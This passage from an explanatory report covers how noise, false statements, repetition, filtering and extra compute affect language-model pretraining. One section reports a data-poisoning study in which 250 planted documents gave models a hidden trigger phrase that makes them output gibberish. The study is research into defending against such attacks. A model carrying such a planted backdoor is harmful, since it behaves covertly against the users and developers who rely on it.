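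Repetitive junk, which described the same 1,000 people over and over, did not reduce the amount of useful knowledge the model stored. This suggests that the damage came from the constant supply of new facts, not from the extra text itself. But Allen-Zhu and Li kept the number of exposures to useful facts fixed, which made training eight times longer. On a fixed compute budget, repetitive junk would cut those exposures to an eighth, so a developer would still want to remove it.

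The 20-fold loss also shrank to a twofold one when every useful biography began with a special token. Allen-Zhu and Li compare the token to a web address such as wikipedia.org, which would let a model learn which sites are worth remembering without anyone rating them. In their test, though, the token separated useful text from junk perfectly, and few websites are entirely useful or entirely junk.

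Useful text can also keep a model from learning other useful text. In *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) mixed similar biographies into FineWeb-Edu. Models of 70 million parameters memorised almost none of the biographies when the biographies made up 25 percent of the mix or less, and began to learn them steadily only above 30 percent. Longer training barely helped. At 20 percent, accuracy was still near zero after each biography had appeared about 3,000 times.

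Gu and colleagues explain this threshold by the limited capacity of a model. Let r be the share of biographies, u the reduction in loss on biographies from one more unit of capacity, and w the corresponding reduction on web text. It pays to store biographies only if

r u > (1 − r) w

A larger model has already learned the easier patterns of web text, so w is smaller and biographies become worth learning at a smaller share of the training data. This competition for capacity may also explain why more exposure helped in the earlier experiment but not in this one. The junk biographies were practically impossible to learn, so a model gained little lasting benefit from using capacity on them, whereas web text contains more patterns than a small model can hold.

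Neither experiment shows how much the surrounding web text reduces what a model learns from a real encyclopedia. Well-known facts also appear on many other pages, unlike the birthday of an invented person.

### Can a better start protect a model?

Guo and colleagues tried to make models less sensitive to noise by training them briefly on artificial sequences before any real text. The sequences came from 1,000 small recurrent networks, which produce one token at a time and keep a running memory. These networks had random, untrained weights, so their output looks like gibberish, but each token depends on earlier ones. The table gives the results on C4 for models with 160 million parameters. The gain is the reduction in loss from training on the artificial sequences first.

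| Random sequences in the corpus | Loss, ordinary start | Loss, artificial start | Gain after 10,000 steps | Gain after 20,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3.627 | 3.603 | 0.024 | 0.021 |
| 10% | 3.659 | 3.628 | 0.031 | 0.021 |
| 30% | 3.719 | 3.681 | 0.038 | 0.028 |
| 50% | 3.818 | 3.761 | 0.057 | 0.031 |

The gain from the artificial start grows with noise, but much of it appears even without noise, so the method is partly a general head start. The gain also shrinks with longer training, most of all at the highest noise level. With 1 billion parameters and 15 percent noise, a model given the artificial start matched the ordinary model's final loss using 49 percent fewer tokens of real text. But these runs used only about 1.6 billion tokens, less than a tenth of what the 20-to-1 rule prescribes, and a head start helps most early in training.

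The method also worked on natural noise. Guo and colleagues scored FineWeb documents by how poorly another language model predicted them, then trained on text from either the most or the least predictable third. The artificial start lowered the loss in both cases, and by more on the less predictable text. They compared only the two kinds of start, so the result doesn't show how much the natural noise harms a model.

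Predictability is an imperfect measure of noise, since a cookie notice is highly predictable and would be classed as clean. One noisy example that Guo and colleagues print is a directory entry with bank branch codes, mixed with an advertisement for loans. Such a page combines a familiar template with details that are nearly impossible to guess, much like the junk biographies. If the results on biographies also hold for web pages, such pages harm a model's memory more than pages that repeat boilerplate.

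### False statements

Unlike irrelevant text, a false statement appears in the same context where a model needs the truth. After "The capital of France is", most pages in a corpus may continue with "Paris" and a few with "Berlin". The assumption behind Ru's theory then fails, and adding capacity does not remove the conflict. If a tenth of the pages continue with "Berlin" and nothing else distinguishes them, the model with the lowest loss gives "Berlin" a probability of 10 percent.

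Errors do less harm when they differ from each other. Suppose half the pages that answer a question are right and the other half are spread evenly over ten wrong answers. A model that reproduces these frequencies gives the right answer 50 percent of the time and each wrong one 5 percent, so the right answer is the most likely. If all the wrong pages give the same answer, it is as likely as the right one.

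Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, tested whether training favours the truth beyond this simple arithmetic. Small models learned from mathematical problems that each appeared twice, once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. Krestnikov then measured

P(correct) / (P(correct) + sum of P over all possible errors)

which is 50 percent for a model that only copies the frequencies. Against random errors, a model with 86 million parameters scored 59 percent. When the wrong solutions all followed one consistent false rule, it scored 49 percent. The usual test, which compares the correct solution with a single wrong one, gave 87 percent for random errors and so greatly exaggerated the preference for truth.

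Smaller models showed no preference for the truth on this measure, and the correct rule slightly beat one consistent false rule of a different design. These scores come from simple mathematics, although Krestnikov also trained models on Wikipedia paragraphs with altered names. They are some reason to worry more about a widely copied myth than about the same number of unrelated mistakes.

A model can learn a false fact without applying it everywhere. In *Misinformation Without Triggers*, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) further trained eight existing models on text that named the wrong capitals for some countries, with 1,000 false statements for each. On direct questions, the models then preferred the false capital 96 to 100 percent of the time. Tian and Rizoiu also tested the models in a game where a model answers seven yes-or-no questions and a fixed rule uses the answers to pick the capital from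 eight cities. The rule picked the false capital only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points more often than after the same training with true statements.

The rule can correct one wrong answer, so some of the damage does not show in the game. Other errors also increased. One model, Gemma-2-9B, picked the right city in 62 percent of games instead of 88, and the false capital accounted for only 10 of the 26 points lost. Later training on the true capitals restored the direct answers but not the decisions in the game.

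Benchmark averages can miss this kind of harm. A 9-billion-parameter model scored 4.4 points lower on MMLU after training on false capitals, but the same training with true capitals lowered the score almost as much. The 0.3-point difference could have been due to chance.

Real misinformation is often harder to isolate than an error such as a wrong capital city. During the Australian bushfires of 2019–20, Facebook posts claimed that police had arrested more than 180 arsonists in New South Wales. Police had taken legal action against 183 people but charged only 24 of them over deliberately lit fires. After training on the posts, a model mentioned arson arrests in 15 of 36 accounts of the fires, compared with 3 after training on corrected posts and 1 after training on neutral text. Some of those 15 accounts left out the false number. All these tests altered models that had already finished pretraining,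 so they don't show how much the same statements would affect a model if they appeared among trillions of other tokens during pretraining.

### Why a percentage can mislead

Some text harms a model even though it makes up almost none of the corpus. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, planted documents in the pretraining data of models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. The documents were meant to make a model produce gibberish after a certain phrase and behave normally otherwise. Planting 100 documents failed, but 250 were enough at every model size.

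Those 250 documents made up 0.0035 percent of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016 percent for the largest, which trained on 260 billion tokens. If the effect had depended on this share, the largest model would have needed more than 5,000 documents. A corpus of that size with only 0.001 percent noise would look almost perfectly clean, but its noise would contain six times as many tokens as the 250 documents.

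The 250 planted documents all taught the same response to a phrase that ordinary text doesn't use, so nothing else in the corpus contradicted them. Accidental errors are rarely so consistent, and most concern subjects that other pages also cover, so the result doesn't mean that any 250 bad pages can change a model. In a separate test with a different planted behaviour, further training on clean text slowly weakened the effect.

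The right measure of noise therefore depends on its kind. For random documents, their share of the corpus is a reasonable guide, because they do harm mainly by taking the place of real text in training. For planted documents that nothing contradicts, the number of documents matters more than their share. For ordinary false statements, the most useful measure is probably their share of the pages on the same subject, because a corpus that is 99.99 percent accurate overall could still be wrong on every page about one small town.

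## How far can repetition and looser filtering stretch the supply of text?

A developer who runs short of good text can train on the same text again or accept pages that a strict filter would reject. A model learns less from a page each time it is repeated, and less from a weaker page even on the first pass. In most experiments, making up to about four passes over a corpus hurt performance very little. With more compute, looser filters become the better choice, and in small experiments with plenty of compute, using no filter gave the lowest loss. This result is much less certain to hold for the whole web.

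### What a repeated token is worth

The standard estimate comes from Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, who trained more than 400 models on parts of C4. The models had 10 million to 9 billion parameters and made up to 1,500 passes over their text. To extend the Chinchilla law to these runs, Muennighoff and colleagues replaced the number of training tokens with the effective data:

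D_eff = U + U R* (1 − e^(−R/R*))

Here U is the number of unique tokens, R is the number of repetitions after the first pass, and R* is a fitted constant. The formula assumes that each pass is worth a fixed fraction, 1 − δ, of the one before. The total is then U(1 + (1 − δ) + (1 − δ)² + …), which the exponential form closely approximates when δ is small. The fit gave R* = 15.4, so each pass is worth about 6 percent less than the previous one. The table shows what this implies.

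| Passes | Effective data, in multiples of the corpus | Worth of a token in the last pass, compared with a fresh one |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.97 | 0.97 |
| 4 | 3.7 | 0.85 |
| 16 | 10.6 | 0.39 |
| 40 | 15.2 | 0.08 |
| No limit | 16.4 | 0 |

A comparison supports the first rows. An 8.7-billion-parameter model trained for four passes over 44 billion tokens had a loss only 0.5 percent higher than the same model trained for one pass over 178 billion tokens. Muennighoff and colleagues also measured accuracy on 19 language tasks with a 4.2-billion-parameter model and found no significant decline up to about four passes.

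By this formula, four passes over the 3.8 trillion tokens of DCLM-Baseline are worth about 14 trillion fresh tokens, and no number of passes could be worth more than about 62 trillion. Repetition doesn't push back the date Epoch AI forecasts any further, though, because its estimate of 300 trillion tokens already accounts for several passes.

The formula can't describe a model that gets worse with more training. Muennighoff and colleagues saw this happen in some runs with many passes, and before fitting the constants they left out the cases they could identify. In *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, Chai and Xiong (2026) therefore measured the value of repetition without assuming a formula. They trained models of 23 to 361 million parameters for 1 to 16 passes and worked out how much fresh text would have given each one the same loss.

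A token in the second pass was worth 0.87 to 1.02 of a fresh one, in line with the earlier formula, but the value then fell faster than the formula predicts. The average repeated token was worth half a fresh one after four or five passes in runs with up to 20 training tokens per parameter, and after about ten passes at 300 tokens per parameter. Under the formula, this takes about 25 passes. In about a quarter of the cases that Chai and Xiong could check, the extra passes left the model worse than a single pass would have.

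They found that the extra loss compared with fresh text, in bits per byte, is about

0.0203 z^1.07, where z = R N/U

and N is the number of parameters. With ten unique tokens per parameter and four passes, z is 0.3 and the extra loss is 0.006 bits per byte, or roughly 0.016 nats per token. A model twice the size, trained for four passes on the same text, would pay about twice that penalty.

This dependence on size helps explain why advice about repetition conflicts. When Chai and Xiong kept the corpus fixed, the best number of passes fell from about 15 for a model with 127 million parameters to 4 for one with 2 billion. When the corpus grew with the model, the best number hardly changed. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) also reports that larger models overfit faster on repeated data, though stronger regularisation reduces the problem. *Bridging Compute- and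 Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) recommends four passes only for models of around 3 billion parameters with about the Chinchilla amount of data, and fewer for larger runs. *Scaling Domain Data Repetition in LLM Pretraining* (2026) finds that for high-quality domains the best number instead rises somewhat with model size, but depends mainly on the domain. Four passes is therefore a reasonable starting point, but developers would need to check it for their own model and corpus.

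All these figures assume that the developer spreads the repetition evenly. Muennighoff and colleagues cite earlier work in which repeating 0.1 percent of the training data 100 times significantly damaged a model. Chai and Xiong raised the loss by up to 0.46 bits per byte by repeating each section of the corpus several times in a row instead of returning to it later. Four planned passes over a corpus are therefore much safer than leaving in a press release that appears on hundreds of sites.

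### Why the best filter loosens as compute grows

Filtering leaves less unique text, so its benefit has to outweigh the harm from repeating that text more often. Muennighoff and colleagues tested this tradeoff with a fixed budget of 84 billion training tokens. Performance on language tasks improved when they kept only the quarter of documents that a model trained on Wikipedia predicted best, and repeated them for almost two passes. It did not improve when they removed every document that had a long overlap with other documents, and repeated the remaining text four times. They recommended filtering mainly for noisy datasets.

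A developer's compute budget also affects this choice. *Scaling Laws for Data Filtering* (Goyal, Maini and colleagues, 2024) showed this with CLIP models, which learn to match images with captions. The pool held 128 million image–caption pairs from Common Crawl. A filter modelled on the one used for the LAION image dataset kept the 10 percent whose captions best matched their images. When training covered 128 million examples, counting repeats, the model trained on the filtered set was about 7.5 points more accurate on average over 18 tasks. Beyond 450 million examples, the model trained on the unfiltered pool was more accurate. By then the model trained on the filtered set had seen each pair about 35 times, compared with three or four times for the other model.

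Goyal and colleagues describe the error after n examples as a n^b + d, where d is the part that training can't remove. The exponent b is negative, and its size measures the "utility" of the data, meaning how quickly new examples reduce the error. They assume that this utility halves after every τ repetitions:

b_(k+1) = b (1/2)^(k/τ)

where k is the number of times the model has already seen the data. The change in the removable part of the error during pass j is then a factor of (n_j/n_(j−1))^(b_j), where n_j is the total number of examples seen by the end of that pass. Muennighoff's formula reduces the amount of effective data and leaves the exponent alone, whereas this one weakens the exponent itself with each pass.

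In their experiments, b was −0.18 for the top tenth of the data by quality score and −0.10 for the fourth tenth. The table compares another pass over the top tenth with the same amount of fresh data from the fourth tenth, assuming that τ is 4 for the top tenth (an illustrative value) and that the fresh data keep their own exponent.

| Pass | Exponent for the repeated top tenth | Error removed by repeating it | Error removed by fresh, weaker data |
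|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −0.151 | 10.0% | 6.7% |
| 4 | −0.107 | 3.0% | 2.8% |
| 5 | −0.090 | 2.0% | 2.2% |
| 10 | −0.038 | 0.4% | 1.0% |

Repeating the good data is better than adding fresh, weaker data up to the fourth pass, but worse from the fifth. The fitted curves crossed at about the same point. For ImageNet, a standard image-recognition test, the curves predicted the best results from the top 10 percent of the pool for up to 100 million training examples, the top 20 percent for up to 350 million, and the top 30 percent beyond that. Goyal and colleagues predicted the results for these mixtures from the separate curves for each tenth of the pool, and the predictions agreed well with the results of models they trained on the mixtures.

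Gao found that strict filters did worse even without repetition, and he blamed the imperfect proxy for quality. The argument about repetition applies even to a filter that ranks every document correctly. But the number of passes may not carry over from images to text. CLIP learns by comparing each image-text pair with many others, so doubling the dataset roughly quadruples the number of possible comparisons. Goyal and colleagues therefore expect the crossing to come much later with a larger pool, and they don't know whether the fitted constants would stay the same for a pool 100 times the size.

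### Ten passes over good text, or one over weaker text

Fang, Pouransari and colleagues (2025), in *Datasets, Documents, and Repetitions*, made a similar comparison for language models and found that strictly filtered text remains useful over many passes. They compared ten passes over DCLM-Baseline with one pass over a set ten times as large, filtered by the looser RefinedWeb rules, so both models trained on the same number of tokens. DCLM-Baseline is roughly the top tenth of the larger set by classifier score.

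Fang and colleagues got a better model from ten passes over the stricter set than from the looser set at several compute budgets, as long as they increased weight decay, a penalty that pulls a model's parameters towards zero. Their largest models had 12.6 billion parameters and trained on 252 billion tokens, the usual 20 tokens per parameter. Repetition still lowered scores. A model trained on a single pass over DCLM-Baseline averaged 0.550 across 22 tasks, while ten passes over a tenth as much of it gave 0.489 with the usual weight decay and 0.523 with double the weight decay.

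This trade-off already matters for the largest runs. At 20 tokens per parameter, a run with C FLOPs needs about √(20C/6) tokens. The table shows how many passes it would take to reach that number over each of three datasets: DCLM-Baseline, the roughly 31 trillion tokens that would remain after applying the RefinedWeb rules to the 240-trillion-token pool, and the full pool.

| Training compute (FLOPs) | Tokens needed | Passes over DCLM-Baseline | Passes over RefinedWeb-style text | Passes over the whole pool |
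|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 10^26 | 41 trillion | 11 | 1.3 | 0.2 |
| 10^28 | 183 trillion | 48 | 6 | 0.8 |
| 10^29 | 577 trillion | 152 | 18 | 2.4 |

The first row matches the figure that Mohri and colleagues cite for the largest recent runs. It is close to the ten-to-one choice that Fang and colleagues tested on far smaller models. At 10^28 FLOPs, a developer with only these sources would need 48 passes over the strict set, far more than has worked well. Real developers also have books, code and newer web pages, but they often need more text because they train on more than 20 tokens per parameter.

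Fang and colleagues expect the result to reverse when text is much scarcer than compute. A few passes over the RefinedWeb-style set would then probably beat heavy repetition of DCLM-Baseline. They also found that strict filtering works better in runs with many tokens per parameter, and worse when the unique text falls below the Chinchilla amount.

A developer can also repeat the best documents more often than the rest. Fang and colleagues tested this on a 280-billion-token sample of DCLM-Baseline that kept its natural duplicates. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on 138 billion tokens of it scored 34.1 on the 22 tasks. Allowing up to five copies of a document, with more copies of those the classifier rated higher, raised the score to 41.2. But giving documents roughly equal numbers of copies raised it to 40.4, so most of the gain probably came from evening out accidental repetition.

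### Training on the unfiltered pool

In May 2026, Mohri and colleagues extended the comparison to a developer with unlimited compute. For each dataset, they looked for the lowest loss achievable with any model size and any length of training. The usual question is which dataset to choose for a given budget. Assuming unlimited compute suits a future in which compute keeps growing but text does not.

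They couldn't train on all of Common Crawl to exhaustion, so they drew random samples of 670 million to 10 billion tokens and treated each as a miniature web. Their models had 15 million to 7 billion parameters. On the smallest sample, they compared the unfiltered text with the five filtered versions described earlier, tuning the weight decay and the number of training steps separately for each. They measured the average loss on the English part of C4, FineWeb-Edu, and Cosmopedia, a collection of machine-written textbooks and stories. All three are fairly clean text, so the tests gave the unfiltered pool no obvious advantage.

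Models with 15 million parameters trained on the unfiltered pool never caught up with those trained on data from the four looser filters, and their curves showed no sign of catching up. At 330 million parameters or more, models trained on the unfiltered pool beat those trained on data from any of the five filters after enough training. Larger models reached this point earlier. The lowest loss, 3.37 nats, came from a 1-billion-parameter model trained on the unfiltered pool.

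The amount of repetition explains much of this. Training on 10 billion tokens takes about 15 passes over a pool of 670 million tokens, but about 115 passes over the 87 million tokens that remain after full RefinedWeb filtering. After that many passes, the model learns little more from the filtered text, so even much weaker text can help.

A good part of the discarded text was ordinary writing in other languages, so the result also doesn't show that most of it was junk that a model learned to tolerate. Some of the gain may come from what a model learns about the world, or about language in general, from Turkish or Spanish pages. Mohri and colleagues found that the pool beat the version filtered only by the English rule, but they didn't separate good foreign text from garbled text.

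### Adding junk on purpose

To test tolerance for junk more directly, Mohri and colleagues added two kinds of bad text to the 670-million-token pool. For the first, they invented 10,000 "words" of three to eight random letters each and strung them together in random order. For the second, they shuffled the words in additional web documents. The largest addition of shuffled text was eight times the size of the original pool, so only about a ninth of the result was intact.

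Both random strings and shuffled documents raised the loss of the smallest model, and the harm shrank as models grew. With random strings, the 330-million-parameter model came close to its result on the original pool, and slightly beat it at a dose of 20 percent. Shuffled documents helped more. After about 11 billion training tokens, the same model did better than on the original pool at every dose of shuffled text except the highest, and Mohri and colleagues expect the highest dose to do better too with longer training.

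A shuffled document still shows which words tend to occur together, so a model can learn from a shuffled "The capital of France is Paris" that "France" and "Paris" are connected. Random strings carry no such information, but a large model can easily recognise them as a separate kind of text. The small benefit from a 20 percent dose might come from regularisation, since any additional text makes it harder for a model to memorise the pool. The same effect could explain part of the gain from shuffled documents. At 11 billion training tokens, the model had passed over the original pool about 16 times when trained on it alone, but only about five times when shuffled text twice the pool's size was added.

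The shuffled text did harm predictions at the start of a document. A model needs a few words to detect whether a document is shuffled, so it has no evidence when predicting the first word. The model trained with shuffled text lost its advantage on that word alone. Mohri and colleagues expect this problem to persist in larger models, but consider it minor because most uses involve much longer passages.

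### Why larger models might tolerate junk

Mohri and colleagues suggest that a large enough model can handle junk with parts of the network that don't interfere with the parts it uses for good text. They demonstrate the idea with a simple linear model that turns an input x into a prediction of an output y. Its capacity is its rank r, the number of independent patterns it can represent. The data come from several tasks, and in task i the correct output is

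y = u_i (v_i · x) + ξ

where u_i and v_i define the pattern to learn and ξ is random noise. The inputs of different tasks point in entirely separate directions, so the model can always tell which task it faces. The lowest possible squared error is then

σ_(r+1)² + σ_(r+2)² + … + E‖ξ‖²

where σ_1², σ_2² and so on are the strengths of the patterns, from largest to smallest. A pattern's strength depends partly on how often its task occurs. The model learns the r strongest patterns, and its error includes the strength of every pattern it has no room for.

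Suppose three tasks have equally strong signals and unrelated outputs, and make up 70, 20 and 10 percent of the data. If the most common task is junk, a model of rank 1 learns only the junk. A model of rank 2 also learns the more common useful task, and a model of rank 3 learns all three, so the junk no longer does any harm.

This account clearly explains how capacity could produce tolerance, but its assumptions remove the two hardest problems. It assumes unlimited data, although developers use junk because data is scarce. It also assumes that the tasks never share an input, so nothing in the junk can contradict the good text. Ru and colleagues made a similar assumption to explain why random text does little damage.

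A second model in the same paper covers contradictions. It treats the answer to a question as a vote among similar training examples. Let P be the share of the vote for the right answer without a filter, and suppose that a filter keeps a fraction t of the votes for the right answer and f of the votes for wrong ones. The filter then lowers the loss on that question by

−ln(P + (1 − P) f/t)

which is positive only if f is smaller than t. If P is 0.9 and the filter keeps wrong votes half as often as right ones, the loss falls by 0.05 nats. If it keeps them twice as often, the loss rises by 0.10. Even a perfect filter could gain only 0.11, because the right answer was already far ahead. Filtering for accuracy therefore matters most on subjects where errors are common.

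To estimate how common they are, Mohri and colleagues searched Common Crawl for pages containing keywords from MMLU questions in four subjects. They had GPT-5 mini, a small OpenAI model, decide whether each page supported or contradicted the correct answer. The table gives the average number of pages per question.

| Subject | Support | Contradict | Related, but neither | Unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
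| World religions | 5.89 | 0.00 | 13.22 | 7.50 |
| Astronomy | 2.03 | 0.14 | 10.14 | 17.41 |
| College biology | 2.67 | 0.17 | 11.07 | 13.40 |
| Medical genetics | 2.80 | 0.23 | 14.30 | 11.23 |

Among pages that support or contradict the correct answer, 6 to 8 percent contradict it in the three science subjects, and none do in world religions. That is reassuring for textbook facts, but these were exam questions with settled answers, and the search favoured subjects with rare keywords. Rare technical terms probably attract fewer false claims than diets, vaccines or elections do. The check also relies on a single model's judgment and covers only about 30 pages per question.

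### Can a large model be both tolerant and unstable?

The tolerance of large models may be compatible with the finding by Zhang and colleagues that deeper models diverge more often when their text contains random tokens. Mohri and colleagues report the best loss over many runs, so a failed run would drop out of the comparison, while Zhang and colleagues count how often runs fail. A larger model could therefore reach a lower loss on noisy text whenever training succeeds and still be more likely to fail.

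The two studies also used different noise. Mohri and colleagues put their junk in separate documents and drew the random strings from 10,000 invented words. Zhang and colleagues mixed random tokens into the documents, and their training runs were least stable when the noise consisted of only a few distinct tokens.

The larger models in the junk experiments were mostly wider rather than deeper. The 1-billion-parameter model is twice as wide as the 330-million-parameter model but has 17 layers, one fewer. Zhang and colleagues found that extra width had little effect on divergence. The 7-billion-parameter model has 32 layers, but Mohri and colleagues trained it with a fifth of the learning rate. A developer planning one very expensive run on unfiltered text would need to consider both results, since they may not have the budget to repeat a failed run.

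### How far does the extrapolation reach?

Mohri and colleagues repeated the comparison with larger samples to find out whether the unfiltered pool would also outperform filtered text at the scale of the real web. They compared the pool only with text filtered by the RefinedWeb rules. For each model size and sample size, they looked for the crossing point, the number of training tokens at which training on the pool first beats the best result the same model can get from the filtered text.

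The crossing comes much later as the pool grows. To reach it, a model with 1 billion parameters needed about one pass over a sample of 670 million tokens, three passes over 2 billion, and ten over 10 billion. The largest sample therefore took about 150 times as many training tokens as the smallest, though it was only 15 times as large. A model with 80 million parameters reached the crossing on the smallest sample but apparently never would on the largest. Larger models needed fewer passes, so the model has to grow along with the pool.

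Mohri and colleagues then made two predictions of the compute needed for the full pool of 240 trillion tokens. One assumed 600 training tokens per parameter, following a recent DeepSeek model, and the other assumed four passes over the pool, following Muennighoff. Both gave about 10^30 FLOPs. That is 2,000 times the 5 × 10^26 they cite for the largest recent runs and ten times the 10^29 that Epoch AI forecasts will be possible in 2030. It is also 20 times the compute at which Villalobos and colleagues expect a single run to need the entire stock of public text. If the predictions are right, unfiltered text will become the better choice only some time after developers have run short of public text.

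The two predictions describe very different training runs, which makes their agreement less reassuring. At 10^30 FLOPs, training on 600 tokens per parameter implies a model with about 17 trillion parameters and about 42 passes over the pool, while training for four passes implies a model with about 170 trillion parameters. The first model is more than 2,000 times the size of the largest model in the study, and the second is about 25,000 times its size.

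The full pool is also 24,000 times the size of the largest sample, while the samples span only a 15-fold range. Both fits match the measured points closely (R² above 0.99), but a small error in slope grows when the fits are extrapolated this far. An error of 0.1 in the exponent linking compute to pool size would change the answer by a factor of 2.7, and an error of 0.3 would change it by a factor of 20.

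Larger samples of the web also contain more copies of the same pages. When Fang and colleagues built DCLM-Baseline from 20 times as many crawl files, the share of near-duplicates rose from 33 to 83 percent. The full pool must therefore hold much less distinct text than its size suggests. The same is true of the filtered version, so it isn't clear which way duplication would move the crossing. Mohri and colleagues think duplicates wouldn't change their general conclusion.

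The evidence also rests mainly on loss. Results on three easy benchmarks, PIQA, ARC-Easy and SocialIQA, followed roughly the same trends but were much noisier. Lower loss on clean English text is a good sign, but it can't show whether a model trained on everything would be as accurate or useful after the later stages of training. The experiments also left out mixture-of-experts models, a common design for large systems that uses only some of the parameters for each token. *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity* (2026) finds that such models overfit more than ordinary ones when text repeats, which might make fresh, unfiltered text more valuable for training them.

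The same paper contains the closest later test of the main claim, which used five mixtures of DCLM-Baseline and unfiltered text from the same pool. Training once on unfiltered text worked better than repeating strictly filtered text, as Mohri and colleagues would predict. But an intermediate filter with some repetition was probably better than either extreme. This fits the results on images, where the best filter loosened gradually. A developer running out of strictly filtered text can add the next-best pages first instead of taking the whole web.

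Better filters could delay the need for that. In *Unlocking Latent Value* (2026), a filter that combined several labels for each document kept about a tenth of the web text ranked just below the top tier. Models trained on that selection did better on reasoning and coding than models trained on the unfiltered top tier, at every compute budget tested. On two coding benchmarks, the loss was 13.7 percent lower. The baselines were individual quality tiers, not the whole pool, so the result doesn't contradict the finding that unfiltered text works better when compute is abundant. But the prediction of 10^30 FLOPs applies only to the RefinedWeb rules. Training on the unfiltered web would probably take even more compute to outperform training with a filter that recovers more good text from the same pages.

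## Can generated text or more compute per token make up for missing data?

A developer who runs short of text can also use more compute per token in training, or have a language model write more text. In small experiments, extra compute was equivalent to having up to about four times as much data, and rewriting web pages was equivalent to having up to 1.8 times as much. But generated text adds its own kind of noise, and a growing share of web pages already contains generated text.

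### Spending more compute on the same text

Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, asked how low the loss can go on a fixed corpus when compute is unlimited. They gave every model the same 200 million tokens from DCLM and measured the loss on other text from that source. The usual approach, repeating the text and enlarging the model, soon stopped lowering the loss because the models overfitted, memorising details that don't help predict new text. Even with the best number of passes for each size, a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million. The best loss was 3.75 nats.

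Much stronger weight decay fixed this. Developers usually set this penalty to 0.1, but the best value was 0.8 for the smallest model and 3.2 for the two largest, about 30 times the usual setting. When Kim and colleagues tuned it together with the learning rate and the number of passes, larger models always did better, and the loss followed

L(N) = 0.05/N^1.02 + 3.43

where N is in billions of parameters. By this formula, no single model could get below 3.43 nats on this corpus, however large it was.

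An ensemble can reach a loss below 3.43. It consists of several models trained separately on the same text, with different random starting weights and document orders. To predict a token, the ensemble averages the models' log-probabilities, which partly cancels whatever each one has memorised by accident. Three models with 300 million parameters each were enough. The ensemble worked best when each model was somewhat overfitted, with twice as many passes over the text and half the weight decay that suited a single model. Extrapolating to an unlimited number of models of unlimited size gives a loss of 3.17.

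Kim and colleagues convert these losses into data efficiency, which is how many times as much text the usual approach would need to do as well. A single 1.4-billion-parameter model with strong weight decay was worth 2.09 times the data, and an ensemble of five was worth 3.75 times. The 5.17 in their abstract is the extrapolated limit. They found similar multiples for corpora of up to 1.6 billion tokens, and the different methods' curves had nearly the same exponent. If that holds, better training lowers the coefficient of the data term and is worth the same multiple of text at any scale. But DCLM-Baseline is more than 2,000 times as large as their largest corpus.

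Scaling up the five-model ensemble in the same proportions to train on all of DCLM-Baseline would take five models of about 27 trillion parameters each and roughly 5 × 10^28 FLOPs, or 100 times the compute of the largest recent runs. If demand for text keeps growing 2.4-fold a year, the 3.75-fold benefit would cover only about 18 months of growth.

A small model can learn to imitate such an ensemble, a method called distillation, and it takes less compute to run. Kim and colleagues had an ensemble of eight 300-million-parameter models generate text, then trained one new model of the same size on a mixture of that text and the original corpus. The new model's loss was 3.36, compared with 3.32 for the ensemble and 3.57 for the best model of that size trained in the ordinary way.

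Benchmark scores also improved. In a test on mathematical text, an ensemble of eight copies of a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, each trained further on 4 billion tokens, averaged 40.6 percent on three benchmarks. One copy trained on the full 73 billion tokens averaged 39.2 percent. The comparison somewhat favors the ensemble because the larger run used the original training settings. Better settings and repeating the data had alone raised the score of a single model trained on the 4 billion tokens from 30.6 to 35.8 percent.

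### Follow-ups in 2026

In 2026, researchers worked on making these gains cheaper and more predictable. Baron, Berman and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Data-Constrained Scaling with Hyperparameter Transfer and Ensembling*, showed that earlier recipes could make the loss rise with more compute, because they kept the same weight decay at every scale. Baron and colleagues found that the best setting is roughly proportional to

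N^0.40 R^0.66 / U^0.87

where N is the number of parameters, R the number of passes and U the number of unique tokens. Doubling the passes therefore calls for about 1.6 times the weight decay, while doubling the unique text nearly halves it. On 100 million tokens of FineWeb, this rule combined with ensembles brought the loss below 3.20 nats, compared with 3.35 for the best result from an earlier recipe. To avoid training every member of an ensemble separately, *q0* (2026) uses snapshots from different points in a single training run.

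Another proposal is to change what the model learns to predict. A diffusion language model fills in randomly masked tokens instead of always predicting the next one. The masks fall in different places on each pass, so the model has partly new predictions to make when text is repeated. Several studies found that diffusion models beat ordinary ones when text was scarce. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, reproduced this result on 100 million tokens, with losses of 3.60 for a diffusion model and 3.88 for an ordinary one. With strong weight decay, the diffusion model's loss was 3.48 and the ordinary model's was 3.42. The two losses aren't strictly comparable, because the diffusion figure is an upper bound, but most of the apparent advantage seems to have come from too little weight decay in the ordinary models.

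Masking still helped a little when Xu and colleagues added it to ordinary training. Their models predicted the next token both in the original text and in a copy with random tokens masked. At 1.4 billion parameters, this lowered the loss from 3.347 to 3.317, and in tests with 200 to 400 million tokens it helped about as much as having 1.3 times as much unique text. It requires a second pass through the network at every step. The largest gains were often on common words that followed rare names, broken word pieces or stray web markup, so training on deliberately damaged text may help a model cope with real noise. *Perturbing Inputs Improves Pretraining Distillation* (2026) applies a similar idea to distillation by corrupting the input of the smaller model, which learns from a larger one.

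### How rephrasing works

Most generated pretraining text today starts from a real web page. A developer prompts a language model to rewrite the page, for example in the style of Wikipedia or as a table of its main facts with a question and answer. The developer then trains a new model on a mixture of rewritten and natural pages.

Suppose a hotel's page mentions, between a booking form and a list of partner sites, that the island's ferry runs from April to October. A language model might rewrite the page as a question about when the ferry runs, followed by a one-line answer. The rewrite adds no facts about the ferry, but it leaves out the booking form, so more of the training goes to the facts. The question-and-answer format is also closer to how people will later use the model. If the developer generates several versions, they share only the facts, so memorising one sentence is no longer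 enough to predict the others.

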